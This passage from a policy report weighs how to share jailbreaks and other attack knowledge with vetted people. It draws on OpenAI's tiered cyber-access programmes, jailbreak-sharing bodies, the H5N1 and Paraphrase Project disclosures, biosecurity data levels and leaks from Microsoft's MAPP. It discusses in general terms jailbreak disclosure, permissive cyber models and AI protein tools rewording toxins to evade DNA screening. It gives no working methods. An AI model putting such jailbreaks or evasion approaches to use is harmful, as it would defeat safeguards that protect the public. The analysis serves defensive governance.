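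OpenAI chose this scale deliberately. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* contrasted it with Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI said it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and that it wanted clear, objective criteria it could increasingly automate. This is fairer to small defenders than an invitation list, but the easiest criteria to automate concern identity, and an attacker with a real passport can meet them.

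OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) shows how responses to similar requests differ by access tier. The default model declined to write a proof of concept for a published flaw, but an approved user got one. The next request was to run the attack against a live address. The approved user's model declined, while the more permissive GPT‑5.5‑Cyber built the tool and tested it on a local practice system. Nothing in the printed request showed that the user had permission to attack that address, so preventing misuse at the top tier depends a good deal on admitting the right people.

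In August 2026 OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders, with two access tiers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders had been running into refusals across the leading models. The lower tier, Daybreak Blue, removes the separate systems that screen requests about hacking, although the model itself can still refuse. Daybreak Red adds models trained to refuse less. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives the share of advanced requests, such as developing chains of exploits, that each version completed in an internal test:

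| Access | Model | Advanced requests completed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.5% |
| Daybreak Blue | GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% |
| Daybreak Red | GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Red approval changes the outcome of almost all these requests, while Blue approval has almost no effect. Blue users still benefit on more routine work, which the test did not cover. The arrangement seems sensible because most applicants can start with Blue, and a mistaken Blue approval gives away much less than a mistaken Red one.

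To get access, individuals must pass a government ID check, further identity screening and checks on signals such as the health of their device. The verification company Persona carries these out for OpenAI, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Individuals must also log in with a physical security key. Biometric Update distinguishes the checks, which connect a real person to the account, from the key, which protects the account afterwards. The key makes it much harder for a thief to use an approved researcher's account, but it doesn't stop approved researchers from misusing their own access.

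Organisations have a separate route. OpenAI's general procedure for verifying organisations may include checking business-registration or tax records and screening for risk. These checks would catch a company that doesn't exist, but probably not the kind of paid intermediary that Conti used.

A contract covers some of what the checks miss. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, which came with an earlier version of the application form, customers vouch that their answers are true and must report any material change. They may use the models only for authorised defensive work, and may not share their credentials or sell access without written consent. OpenAI can suspend customers at its sole discretion, and customers must cover third-party claims arising from a breach. Under these terms, an established company has much more to lose than a shell company set up last month.

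OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Cyber in November 2026 (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). Even organisations already in the Red tier need separate approval to use it, and OpenAI accepts requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

OpenAI says on its current application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and work in combination with its other safeguards. After finding a technical issue in its verification process, the company removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. It apologised for the error but did not describe it, so outsiders can't tell whether it had let in people who should have failed verification.

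OpenAI's support staff cannot override a verification decision or give rejected applicants details of the checks behind it. This secrecy makes the checks harder to game, but it also keeps honest applicants who were wrongly rejected from learning what to correct.

### What carries over from models to knowledge

A scheme for jailbreaks could use almost the same admission process. The Model M researcher could ask applicants for the same documents and have the same sort of company check them. OpenAI's experience suggests that thousands of people can get through such a process.

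The monitoring that follows admission would not carry over. In April OpenAI warned that it might limit the permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain, and for those who come through other companies' platforms, because it knows less about who they are and what they are doing. By the same reasoning, handing over a jailbreak prompt calls for the most caution about who receives it.

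The programmes' results are also hard to apply to attack knowledge. The figures in the August announcement measure how often models help approved users, not how often those users do harm.

Security firms in Daybreak's partner programme use the restricted models on behalf of their customers, without giving those customers access (OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026)). A jailbreak scheme could limit sharing in a similar way. A trusted tester would run the Model M prompt against another company's model and report whether it worked, without handing over the prompt. This would suit a company that only wants to know whether it has a problem. To fix the problem, its engineers would probably need the prompt, or at least the method.

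### Who already receives attack knowledge about AI

Jailbreak sharing is at an earlier stage, and the checks are simpler. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum announced that all its member companies, which then included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. Membership serves as the credential. The Forum admits companies that develop frontier models and show a commitment to safety, so it doesn't need to check whether a recipient has a use for a jailbreak.

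The Forum's members are probably the easiest group to vet. They are few, well known and able to act on what they learn, and each has its own models that a leaked jailbreak might work on. A member that handles reports carelessly also risks receiving fewer of them. But the Forum can vet only the companies. Each member decides which of its employees read a report, and the others must trust that decision, much as Netragard had to trust Hacking Team's. Competitors may also hesitate to tell one another about embarrassing failures, which would reduce leaks only by reducing what is shared.

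Membership also leaves out many people who could use the material. Academic researchers don't develop frontier models, and the Chinese companies behind many of the best open-weight models were not among the members that signed. If the Model M jailbreak also worked on a model from one of those companies, that company would get no warning under the agreement.

Mozilla's 0DIN admits a wider group because it sells early access to its reports. Charging for access provides some vetting, since a business contract usually leaves a name, an address and a bank record, and it deters people who are only curious. But Conti's purchase shows that a price does little to deter a profitable gang, and a seller has a financial reason to approve a doubtful buyer that a non-profit committee would not have. Customers also see the reports long before the public does, which gives legitimate ones time to prepare a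 defence but lets malicious ones use the jailbreak wherever the flaw remains unfixed.

At the other extreme, a paper's author may screen requests alone. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026), a study of how models hold up over long conversations, publishes the software for running its tests but withholds the prompts that worked. Researchers who want the full material to replicate the study can ask the author. The paper also withholds descriptions of two of the harmful tasks and offers summaries of them to "verified AI safety researchers", but it gives no procedure for verifying anyone. Oddly, the stated condition is stricter for a summary of a task than for the prompts, which are presumably more useful to an attacker.

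Owiredu-Ashley did not notify the models' developers before publication, reasoning that the study had found no new technical flaw and that the general types of attack were already public. If that is right, loose screening in this case will do little harm. But because the developers were not notified, they have to request the prompts like everybody else.

Screening by the author costs almost nothing, and it lets a student with no famous employer make a case to someone who understands the work. But a lone author can do little more than look up an applicant's web page, check that the email address matches and ask for a reason. The fake companies that applied for Brute Ratel licences were set up to pass tougher checks. Authors also have reasons not to refuse, since they want others to replicate and cite their work, and a refusal may offend a future colleague or reviewer. Some biologists with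 dangerous data have avoided the problem by passing requests to a review committee at IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation.

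## Restricted access to hazardous biology

Biologists tried to share dangerous results selectively long before IBBIS set up its review committee. Their best-known attempt, in 2011 and 2012, failed largely because nobody was prepared to manage who got access to the results.

### The bird flu papers

By 2011, H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, probably from infected birds. It did not spread between people, but health officials feared it might start to. That year, Ron Fouchier's team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin-Madison altered the virus so it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for humans. Fouchier sent his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

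The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both papers. The board advises the government on legitimate research that people could misuse. According to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*, eight members received the manuscripts by courier that October, with orders to protect them and destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, along with two dozen non-voting members and advisers, and the group deliberated for five and a half weeks.

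According to the Royal Society of Biology's *Avian Flu*, the board proposed that the journals publish the central finding, that H5N1 could become transmissible between ferrets. The specific mutations and other details would go only to researchers and health officials who could directly apply them. In the Model M example, this would mean announcing that a jailbreak exists and gating the method. The board's chair said that the board did not intend to cut off anyone with a legitimate need to know, according to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*.

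The board could advise on publication but had no legal authority over it, as *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* points out. Its plan also depended on a system that did not exist. Someone would have had to decide which people in which countries needed the details, distribute those details and take responsibility for any leak. In *One Study, Two Paths*, Ken Berns, a member of the board, says that there was no good international mechanism for this and that "no agency was willing to take it on".

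International politics made the job of controlling access less attractive. Many of the people with the best claim to the details worked in countries where the virus was infecting poultry, and the United States would have decided which of them qualified for its list of approved recipients. The National Academies' *Official Statements* lists a World Health Organization (WHO) statement of 30 December 2011, in which the WHO warned that the research could undermine its new framework for pandemic flu. Under that framework, countries share virus samples and expect benefits such as vaccines in return. A country has less reason to keep sending samples if it is refused the results.

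Export law also made a restricted paper harder to share than a public one. American and European rules largely exempt public information, so anyone can send a published paper abroad. If the details are unpublished, a scientist may need a licence to send them to selected colleagues in other countries.

The Dutch government applied these rules to Fouchier, holding that he needed an export licence even to send his revised manuscript to *Science* in the United States. He objected but applied, and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013. An appeal court set that ruling aside in 2015 without settling the question, because Fouchier already had his licence and had nothing more to gain from a decision. Dutch officials therefore had a legal power to hold up publication, which the American board lacked. But the licence covered only sending the manuscript to the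 journal. Anyone could read the paper once *Science* printed it, so the licensing requirement could delay or prevent publication but could not limit the paper to approved readers.

### How the board reversed itself

In February 2012 the WHO brought flu researchers and health officials together in Geneva. The meeting led to a letter in which 22 of them, from 11 countries, called for full publication. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* reports that the NSABB's chair, Paul Keim, and Anthony Fauci, then head of the US infectious disease institute, did not support that call.

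The US government then asked the board to look at revised manuscripts, in which both scientists had clarified their results. According to the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), over two days in late March the board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after further scientific review. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

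Members gave two reasons for the change. They had come to think the research was less dangerous than it first seemed and, by Berns's account, had found that redaction was unworkable. It is unclear how much each reason mattered. If the second mattered much, the case is a poor test of whether the details were safe to publish, because even if the paper had been more dangerous, the board would still have had to choose between full publication and none.

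Michael Osterholm, one of the six dissenters, made a similar complaint. He wrote in a letter, quoted in CIDRAP's *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*, that the board had "just kicked the can down the road to the next manuscript", since Fouchier had already told members about a further result. The same article reports that people kept looking for a way to share such details with a limited group after the vote. Two years later, Ehrlich's *H5N1* (2014) still found no consensus on how to oversee such research.

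### A botulinum toxin that turned out to be treatable

In 2013, Jason Barash and Stephen Arnon of the California Department of Public Health reported what looked like a new type of botulinum toxin, found in a baby with botulism. Botulinum toxin is one of the most poisonous substances known, and the existing antitoxins did not seem to work well against this version. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published the discovery without the toxin's genetic sequence, which the scientists planned to withhold until doctors had a treatment. This restriction involved fewer people and less information than the earlier one, and it ended in a more orderly way.

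Later tests at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention showed that the toxin was a hybrid with parts resembling two known types, and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. This removed the reason for secrecy, and the sequence became public.

It seems harsh to call the restriction a mistake, even though existing medicine could handle the danger. Nobody knew that in 2013, and withholding a sequence for a couple of years does less harm than publishing one that turns out to have no treatment. The scientists also gave a reason that other people could test. A finder who withholds the Model M prompt could likewise name the result that would end the restriction, such as a classifier that blocks the whole family of attacks. Someone else should run the test early, because the person who withholds a finding may have the most alarming view of it.

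### The Paraphrase Project

The Paraphrase Project, led by Microsoft, is the closest biological parallel to a jailbreak. Companies that make DNA use software to check each order for known toxins and pathogens. In late 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann found that freely available AI protein-design tools could reword a toxin, much as a writer paraphrases a sentence, so that the software no longer recognised it. Two large DNA companies tested their software on thousands of reworded versions of one toxin, and it missed them.

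The team worked on computers and did not make the toxins, so it tested whether the software would miss the altered proteins but not whether they were toxic. A White House biosecurity official nonetheless called the finding the first zero-day in AI and biosecurity.

Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff and borrowed the emergency-response procedure that software companies use for such flaws. Deciding whom to tell was hard. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, the team's rule of thumb was to include anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours. The rule is sensible for an embargo because telling such people gives away little. It would work less well for a universal jailbreak, because many people are close to being able to find one.

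On Microsoft's research podcast, Wittmann recalled that the major screening systems had a first patch within a week or two. But a patch that catches one reworded toxin may miss others, so the team extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and ten from viruses, and improved the software against the larger set. The confidential work took ten months in all. In about July 2024, the team told members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium about the flaw and where to get the updated software. The consortium, an industry group, now has more than 40 members in ten countries.

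Up to this point the project was ordinary coordinated disclosure, and it went well. There were few defenders, they already belonged to a common organisation, and most needed only the updated software, not details of the attack.

Deciding what to publish took much longer, between a year and a half and nearly two years by Wittmann's estimate. The team consulted governments, biosecurity organisations and technical experts, who disagreed with one another. Some thought nobody could build defences without the details, while others thought the possible consequences were too severe to share anything. A first version in December 2024 left out a good deal. Reviewers at *Science* then asked for some of the sensitive details, and the team proposed permanently restricting access to them. *Science* accepted the proposal and published the paper in October as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening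 against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025). Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to dangerous information.

### How the IBBIS gate works

The authors first sorted their material by asking what a malicious person could do with each item that public tools did not already allow. This let them restore much of what the first version had left out, and it left three kinds of material to restrict, which Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS described on the podcast. The reworded sequences would save an attacker some work, and having them with a record of which ones the software had caught would save quite a bit more. The code would give them the whole process ready-made. MLCommons similarly lets only authorised reviewers see its record of which attack went with which request.

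A researcher who wants restricted material applies to IBBIS and gives their identity, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Alexanian said the team had started by asking what should rule somebody out, and that most people with a reason to see the data should get it. An applicant without a recognised institution can explain why they don't have one.

IBBIS promises rejected applicants a list of reasons and a chance to reply. OpenAI's cyber programme gives no such details, which makes its checks harder to game. A committee that reads each application probably needs that protection less, though, than an automated system that handles thousands.

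Successful applicants sign a usage agreement with non-disclosure terms before they receive anything. Once they have the files, the scheme depends mostly on their following the agreement. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes an unnamed small organisation whose tool and datasets closely match those of the Paraphrase Project. While designing its scheme, the organisation expected to spend staff time on every applicant and possibly legal fees on the agreements. It also had to consider export controls, the same kind of rules that Fouchier had faced.

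The scheme lets IBBIS declassify and release material once the risk has fallen. If IBBIS closes, another trusted organisation takes over. Microsoft also gave IBBIS a permanent endowment to pay for storage, distribution and review. The endowment is modelled on the one that funds Stanford's hundred-year study of AI. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* presents the arrangement as a template for sensitive research in other fields.

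The endowment may be the most important part of the arrangement. The NSABB had a reasonable plan in 2011 but no institution to carry it out, and the Paraphrase team found a willing institution and paid it. Microsoft's problem was also easier, because its restricted files mattered to a small group of specialists and no country had supplied virus samples expecting to see the results.

Outsiders cannot tell how well the gate works, because neither Microsoft's accounts nor the team's later research gives the number of requests, approvals or refusals. The committee may be strict, may approve nearly everyone, or may have received almost no applications. IBBIS could publish these figures annually without revealing anything dangerous, and the refusal rate would be especially useful to anyone planning a similar scheme for jailbreaks.

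The quick repair is not evidence that restricting access works either, because people from the screening companies and DNA makers co-wrote the paper and had the details long before IBBIS began taking applications. The restricted access is for later researchers who want to check the results or build better software, and there is no public evidence yet on how well it serves them.

The team has since tested the patches against a harder version of the attack, in which someone orders a reworded protein in small pieces to escape detection (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*). They cut the genes for 5,505 reworded proteins into about 700,000 fragments and ran them through four screening programs. Two of the programs caught short fragments reliably without further changes, and updated versions of the other two improved. The team used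 only proteins that at least three of the four programs had already caught whole, which somewhat favored the programs. The result shows that cutting up a detectable order rarely hides it, but not how many reworded proteins escape detection altogether.

Wittmann and colleagues also warn that this type of software will fail if AI tools become able to design working proteins that look very little like natural ones. A laboratory study with harmless proteins suggests that the tools it tested may not be able to produce proteins that both work and evade the patched software. This is reassuring about the restricted files, because many of their sequences may not work. The laboratory study's supplementary data are nevertheless available only through IBBIS. The declassification rule will be hard to apply, because better design tools would make the old files less useful to attackers, who could generate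 their own, but would also make the software less reliable.

### Two proposals for biological AI

The Paraphrase gate covers the files of one research team. In early 2026, two groups proposed rules for much larger areas of biology.

Carter and Butchello wrote their framework for NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. The framework sorts AI tools for biology into four risk levels. A tool that predicts whether two proteins will interact belongs at the lowest level. A tool belongs at the highest level if its developers trained it on the genomes of dangerous pathogens and checked it with new experiments on variants.

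Users face more checks at higher levels. Anyone may access a level 1 tool. At level 2, developers check a contact address and an affiliation. At level 3, they also confirm the user's identity, for example by video call or government document, and look for signs that the user belongs to the scientific community, such as publications or a company with a relevant mission. At level 4, they ask for evidence of a specific project, such as a grant, and may contact a colleague who knows about it. Carter and Butchello suggest learning from existing access checks, including those of UK Biobank and of DNA companies, which require even more for risky orders.

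These requirements apply to people who want their own copy of the whole model. Someone who uses a tool through an API, an interface to a copy on the developer's computers, has to meet only the standard for the level below, because the developer can still monitor use and refuse requests. Nobody can do that after handing over a jailbreak prompt, so by NTI's logic a prompt should never qualify for the lower standard.

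Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, would restrict the data that developers use to train such tools. Some of the same people published a version in *Science* as *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026). They propose five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs), based on what an AI model could learn from the data, with controls that accumulate from one level to the next:

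| Level | What a model could learn | Main control added |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | None, though providers may monitor use |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex life | Managed access, with logs and download limits |
| BDL-2 | Traits such as host range, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Accredited identity and hardware keys |
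| BDL-3 | Traits such as transmissibility and resistance to treatment, for virus families likely to infect humans | Approval of each use, in a secure research environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus worse than its known natural forms | Screening in advance, with further checks in the secure environment |

There is some evidence that withholding data weakens a model. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left viral data out of training, and both models did worse on tasks involving viruses. When some of Bloomfield's co-authors later trained Evo 2 on sequences from viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting such sequences. This result supports the proposal by confirming that the data matter, but it also shows that anyone with the data can undo a developer's decision to leave them out.

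The higher levels are based on the assumption that the danger comes from experimental data linking a virus's genes to its behaviour. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences alone. If that approach generalises, much of the danger would lie in sequence data, which is only lightly controlled at BDL-1, and they would have to revise the levels. They propose restricting only new data, which avoids a futile attempt to recall data already online but leaves a large amount of older data open.

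The secure research environment is the biosecurity measure most worth copying for jailbreaks. Researchers send their code to the data and get back only results that someone has checked, whereas IBBIS sends its files out. OpenSAFELY already works this way for English health records. A trusted tester could do the same for safeguard researchers by running the jailbreak prompts against a new safeguard for Model M and returning only a score. But the environment needs secure computers and staff to check the results, and nobody has yet shown that it works for training large AI models.

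The two groups disagree somewhat about who should decide. Carter and Butchello leave most decisions to developers and the platforms that host their tools, and they want flexible criteria because fixed ones tend to favour rich and established institutions. One of their interviewees wanted a human to judge applications for this reason. Bloomfield and colleagues worry more about arbitrary judgement. They note that the National Institutes of Health committees that control access to human genetic data can take months over a request and offer little or no way to appeal. They want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board that would write objective rules, with guaranteed deadlines, a right of appeal, and the same duties for private companies as for publicly funded laboratories. For comparison, Biohub's *Request for Research Access*, a form already in use for researchers who want to use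 restricted sequences, warns that review may take up to 30 days.

A rule that local staff can't bend treats applicants alike, but it also turns away honest applicants whose situations nobody foresaw. Most requests for access to jailbreaks would probably come from a few hundred people, so human judgement with an appeal to someone outside the scheme looks like the better compromise there, though a larger scheme would need firmer rules.

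Whether scientists cooperate with either proposal may depend on their incentives. A University of Virginia academic who sits on promotion committees argues in *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) that such committees took years to start crediting openly released software, and that most would not value a managed release the same way. A young researcher who restricts a risky model would therefore do extra work, pay to host it and get less credit. Carter and Butchello suggest that funders cover the computing costs, which would solve only part of this problem. They also report that some scientists may not want to identify themselves to gain access, for fear that their research interests will make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation.

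### Whether data levels would have slowed the response to COVID-19

The same academic tested the data levels against a real emergency in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Chinese scientists openly shared the virus's first genome on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech were using such data to choose vaccine candidates before the WHO declared a pandemic in March. Much of that work would probably have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4.

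Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift the restrictions on any pathogen that is causing a significant outbreak. But somebody would have to decide when an outbreak is significant. In January 2020 nobody knew how far the virus would spread, and a decision might have been needed before a panel had even met. Open data helped most in those weeks, when officials were least sure that they faced an emergency.

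The argument is a thought experiment and does not estimate how many days of delay the levels would have caused. The genome would probably have counted as BDL-1, where the controls are mostly logs and download limits, so the first step might have gone ahead with little delay. Delays to the later experiments are a greater worry. One remedy would be to have restrictions lapse automatically when health authorities report a new human outbreak, unless a panel acts to restore them. This would occasionally release dangerous data during a false alarm, which seems acceptable if such alarms are rare.

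Jailbreaks could create a similar emergency. If criminals began using the Model M attack widely, every company with a similar model would need the details within hours, and a committee that meets monthly would be too slow. A scheme could include a rule, set in advance, that gives all affected developers access to the method as soon as there is evidence of active use.

### What older controls on materials show

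Governments have restricted dangerous biological materials for much longer than they have restricted information, and researchers have measured some of the effects. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the United States tightened its rules on "select agents", the dangerous pathogens and toxins on a government list. Laboratories had to register, and their staff had to pass government background checks.

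Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) compared publications on anthrax and Ebola before and after the new laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common bacterium the laws did not cover, as a control. Research on anthrax and Ebola grew after 2002, with more papers, more authors and more collaboration between institutions. But it became much less efficient, as the funding per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold. Authors also left the field and were replaced faster than before, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research.

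The higher cost cannot be attributed entirely to the rules. The government greatly increased biodefence funding in the same years, and laboratories may have spent much of the money on buildings and equipment that did not lead to papers for some time. Comparison with a control organism that did not receive a similar increase can't separate the effect of this spending from the effect of the rules.

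The study also concerns permission to keep live pathogens, and scientists without that permission could still read the published papers. A gate for jailbreaks would not require sealed laboratories or guards, so it should cost far less per researcher. But it could be more damaging in another way, because researchers who can't see an attack can't study it even in theory. The growth in papers is therefore weak evidence that a field would flourish under restrictions on information.

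In 2023 Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt, working from MIT, tested whether restrictions on materials stop orders that should be refused. With the FBI's approval, they sent 38 DNA companies lightly disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which caused the deadliest flu pandemic on record. Thirty-six of the companies supplied the fragments.

This is a poor result for the industry, but the count does not show why companies shipped the orders. Their software may have missed the sequence, or their staff may have trusted the customer. The test also came before the Paraphrase team distributed its patches, so companies might ship fewer of the same orders today. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that about 80% of commercial providers, not all of them, would need to screen orders to reduce the risk meaningfully, provided that attackers cannot tell which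 ones don't.

Scientists had published the 1918 genome years before the test, so the test cannot show what secrecy would have achieved. Once such information is public, public safety depends on the companies that check orders, and in 2023 nearly all of the companies tested let the orders through. This strengthens the case for restricting some new findings, but it is also a reason to repair the screening, because information that is already public cannot be withdrawn.

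Alexanian pointed out on the podcast that biology has this second barrier because a design does no harm until someone makes it. Weapons advice from a jailbroken Model M also does no harm until someone makes the weapon, but if the jailbreak produces working code for breaking into computers, the attacker can run it at once.

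## Leaks from vetted recipients

Anyone who shares attack knowledge relies on every approved recipient to keep it private. The IBBIS gate is too new to show how well recipients do this. Software security and medical research have longer records, which include several publicly known leaks.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security firms

Microsoft issues most of its security fixes on the second Tuesday of each month. In 2008 it set up the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) to protect customers who have not yet installed the latest fixes. Member firms receive details of the flaws before the fixes come out, so that their security products can block attacks from the day of release.

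To join Microsoft's programme, a firm must sign an NDA, sell products that protect Microsoft's customers and build its own protections from the vulnerability details it receives. Firms that make attack tools can't join, even if the tools are for authorised testing. Applicants must show that they can keep the data safe and disclose any duty to report flaws to third parties. Members then report on how they used the details after 10 days and again after 30. These reports are a better test of a firm's purpose than an application form, because a firm that never builds protections can lose its membership.

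In March 2012 Microsoft patched a serious flaw in the remote desktop feature of Windows. Two days later it learned of public code that could crash unpatched machines. Luigi Auriemma, who had found the flaw, suspected that the leak occurred after Microsoft sent code to its partners (ESJ, 2012). Microsoft confirmed in *Proof-of-concept code available for MS12-020* (Wee, 2012) that the public code appeared to match what MAPP members had received.

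Microsoft then expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, for breaching its NDA. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*, the firm had leaked proof-of-concept code. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* noted that Microsoft would not explain how it had traced the leak or exactly what the firm had done. The damage was probably small, because the patch was already out and Wee knew of no public code that could take over a machine.

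A suspected leak in 2021 involved much more serious attacks. On February 23 Microsoft sent members proof-of-concept code for unpatched flaws in Exchange, its email server software. Attacks on Exchange spread widely about five days later, shortly before Microsoft released patches on March 2. Several security firms thought the attackers' tools resembled Microsoft's code, according to SiliconANGLE (2021). Windows Central's *Attack on Microsoft Exchange servers may have been caused by a leak* reported that Microsoft had looked into at least two Chinese companies.

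However, the attacks had begun in early January, weeks before members received the code. A leak therefore can't explain where the exploit came from, though it might explain why more groups had it by late February. Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak* listed other possibilities, including a sale on an underground market and sharing among the attackers. MAPP had about 80 members, roughly ten of them in China, and only some members received the code. Gizmodo reported that Microsoft would not say whether any of the recipients were Chinese.

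### The SharePoint attacks of July 2025

SharePoint is Microsoft software for sharing documents, and many organisations run it on their own servers. In July 2025 attackers compromised more than 400 of those servers within five days, according to Rapid7's *ToolShell Exploitation Threat Report*. The victims included at least half a dozen US government agencies. Microsoft blamed two Chinese state groups and a third group, probably also based in China, that installed ransomware (*Disrupting active exploitation of on-premises SharePoint vulnerabilities*, 2025).

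Accounts differ on when the attacks began. Microsoft's analysis suggests that the first attempts came on July 7, while the earliest exploitation that the security company Sophos could confirm was on July 17 (*SharePoint ToolShell vulnerabilities being exploited in the wild*, 2025). The difference matters because Microsoft released its first patches on July 8, between the two dates.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
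|---|---|
| May 15–17 | Researchers demonstrate the attack at Pwn2Own, a hacking contest in Berlin; Microsoft learns of the two flaws involved |
| June 24 | Microsoft first notifies MAPP members |
| July 3 and 7 | Microsoft notifies members again |
| July 7 | Earliest attempted attacks, according to Microsoft |
| July 8 | Microsoft releases its first patches |
| July 14 | Code White, a German security firm, announces that it has reproduced the attack |
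| July 17 | Earliest attack that Sophos could confirm |
| July 18 | Eye Security, a Dutch firm, reports a campaign that gets past the patches |
| July 19 | Microsoft acknowledges the attacks and lists two related flaws |
| July 21 | Microsoft completes its fixes |

Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors, supplied the notification dates. He told Reuters that someone in MAPP had most likely used the information to create the exploits, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw*. Most of the attack traffic came from China, and the first attempts came on the day of the third notification. In an interview with *The Register*, quoted in Slashdot's *Did a Vendor's Leak Help Attackers Exploit Microsoft's SharePoint Servers?*, Childs also found it suspicious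 that the attackers' exploit could defeat a patch Microsoft had not yet released. Childs is well placed to judge, but his employer runs Pwn2Own, so it had an interest in where people looked for the leak.

The point about the patch is weaker than it sounds. Microsoft links the July 7 attempts to the two original flaws, and Eye Security reported that attackers got past the patch on July 18. The attackers may therefore have had ten days to study the patch before they had to bypass it. This is uncertain because, as SecurityWeek pointed out, Microsoft's account left some confusion about which flaws the attackers had used.

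The patch was also easy to bypass. Kaspersky, a Russian security company, found that a tiny change to the exploit was enough. It also found that the exploit closely resembled one from 2020, so an attacker who knew the older flaw could have found the new ones without a leak. Satnam Narang of the security firm Tenable noted that a researcher had used Google's Gemini model to help reproduce the attack, and suggested that attackers could have done the same. They would already have needed to know roughly where to look.

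The contest is a less convincing source. People there knew by mid-May that the attack was possible, but Techzine reports Eye Security's view that almost nothing was known then about how it worked. Attackers who saw an announcement that SharePoint could be broken would have learned which product to examine, which is the first level of detail in the Model M example.

A leak from MAPP could therefore plausibly explain the July 7 attempts, but the mass attacks could have happened without one. Code White reproduced the exploit within six days of the first patches, and skilled attackers could have done the same. Most of the known damage came after that. Even if Microsoft proved that a member had leaked the details, the leak might account for only a small share of the 400 compromised servers.

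### Microsoft's response

Bloomberg's *Microsoft Probing Whether Cyber Alert Tipped Off Chinese Hackers* (2025) reported on July 25 that Microsoft was investigating a possible leak. In August, the company said it had already cut back what it gave to firms in countries, such as China, that require them to report flaws to the government. Those firms would receive a general written description instead of proof-of-concept code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025).

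FDD's *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from a Washington think tank, argues that the change appears to confirm that Beijing was passing MAPP details to its hackers. This overstates the evidence, because Microsoft would have had good reason to make the same change if it merely suspected a leak or wanted to avoid another accusation.

Microsoft has also limited how early members receive details. In 2025 the first SharePoint notification went out two weeks before the patches. Firms with a mandatory reporting duty now get general information six hours before a patch is released. Other new members get 24 hours' notice, and experienced ones get five days. Members of an invitation-only top tier help Microsoft test its guidance. If a firm with six hours' notice leaks what it receives, attackers get the information at most six hours before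 they can study the patch itself.

The rule is easy to apply because it depends on a country's law, so Microsoft doesn't have to prove that a particular firm misbehaved. It also treats careful and careless firms in the same country alike. Mei Danowski, who researches Chinese cybersecurity, said in The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) that two of the oldest Chinese security firms were reasonable partners if they were not on a sanctions list. Other experts quoted there worried that Chinese security companies are more willing than others to take part in offensive hacking. Microsoft still lists many Chinese firms as members, including Alibaba and Baidu.

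A scheme for jailbreaks could copy the limit on proof-of-concept code more easily than the short notice periods. Microsoft can set a short notice period by counting back from a patch date. If the maker of Model M has no fix in sight, the researcher has no such date, and a leak gives attackers an advantage of unknown length.

### Peter Williams and the exploits from Trenchant

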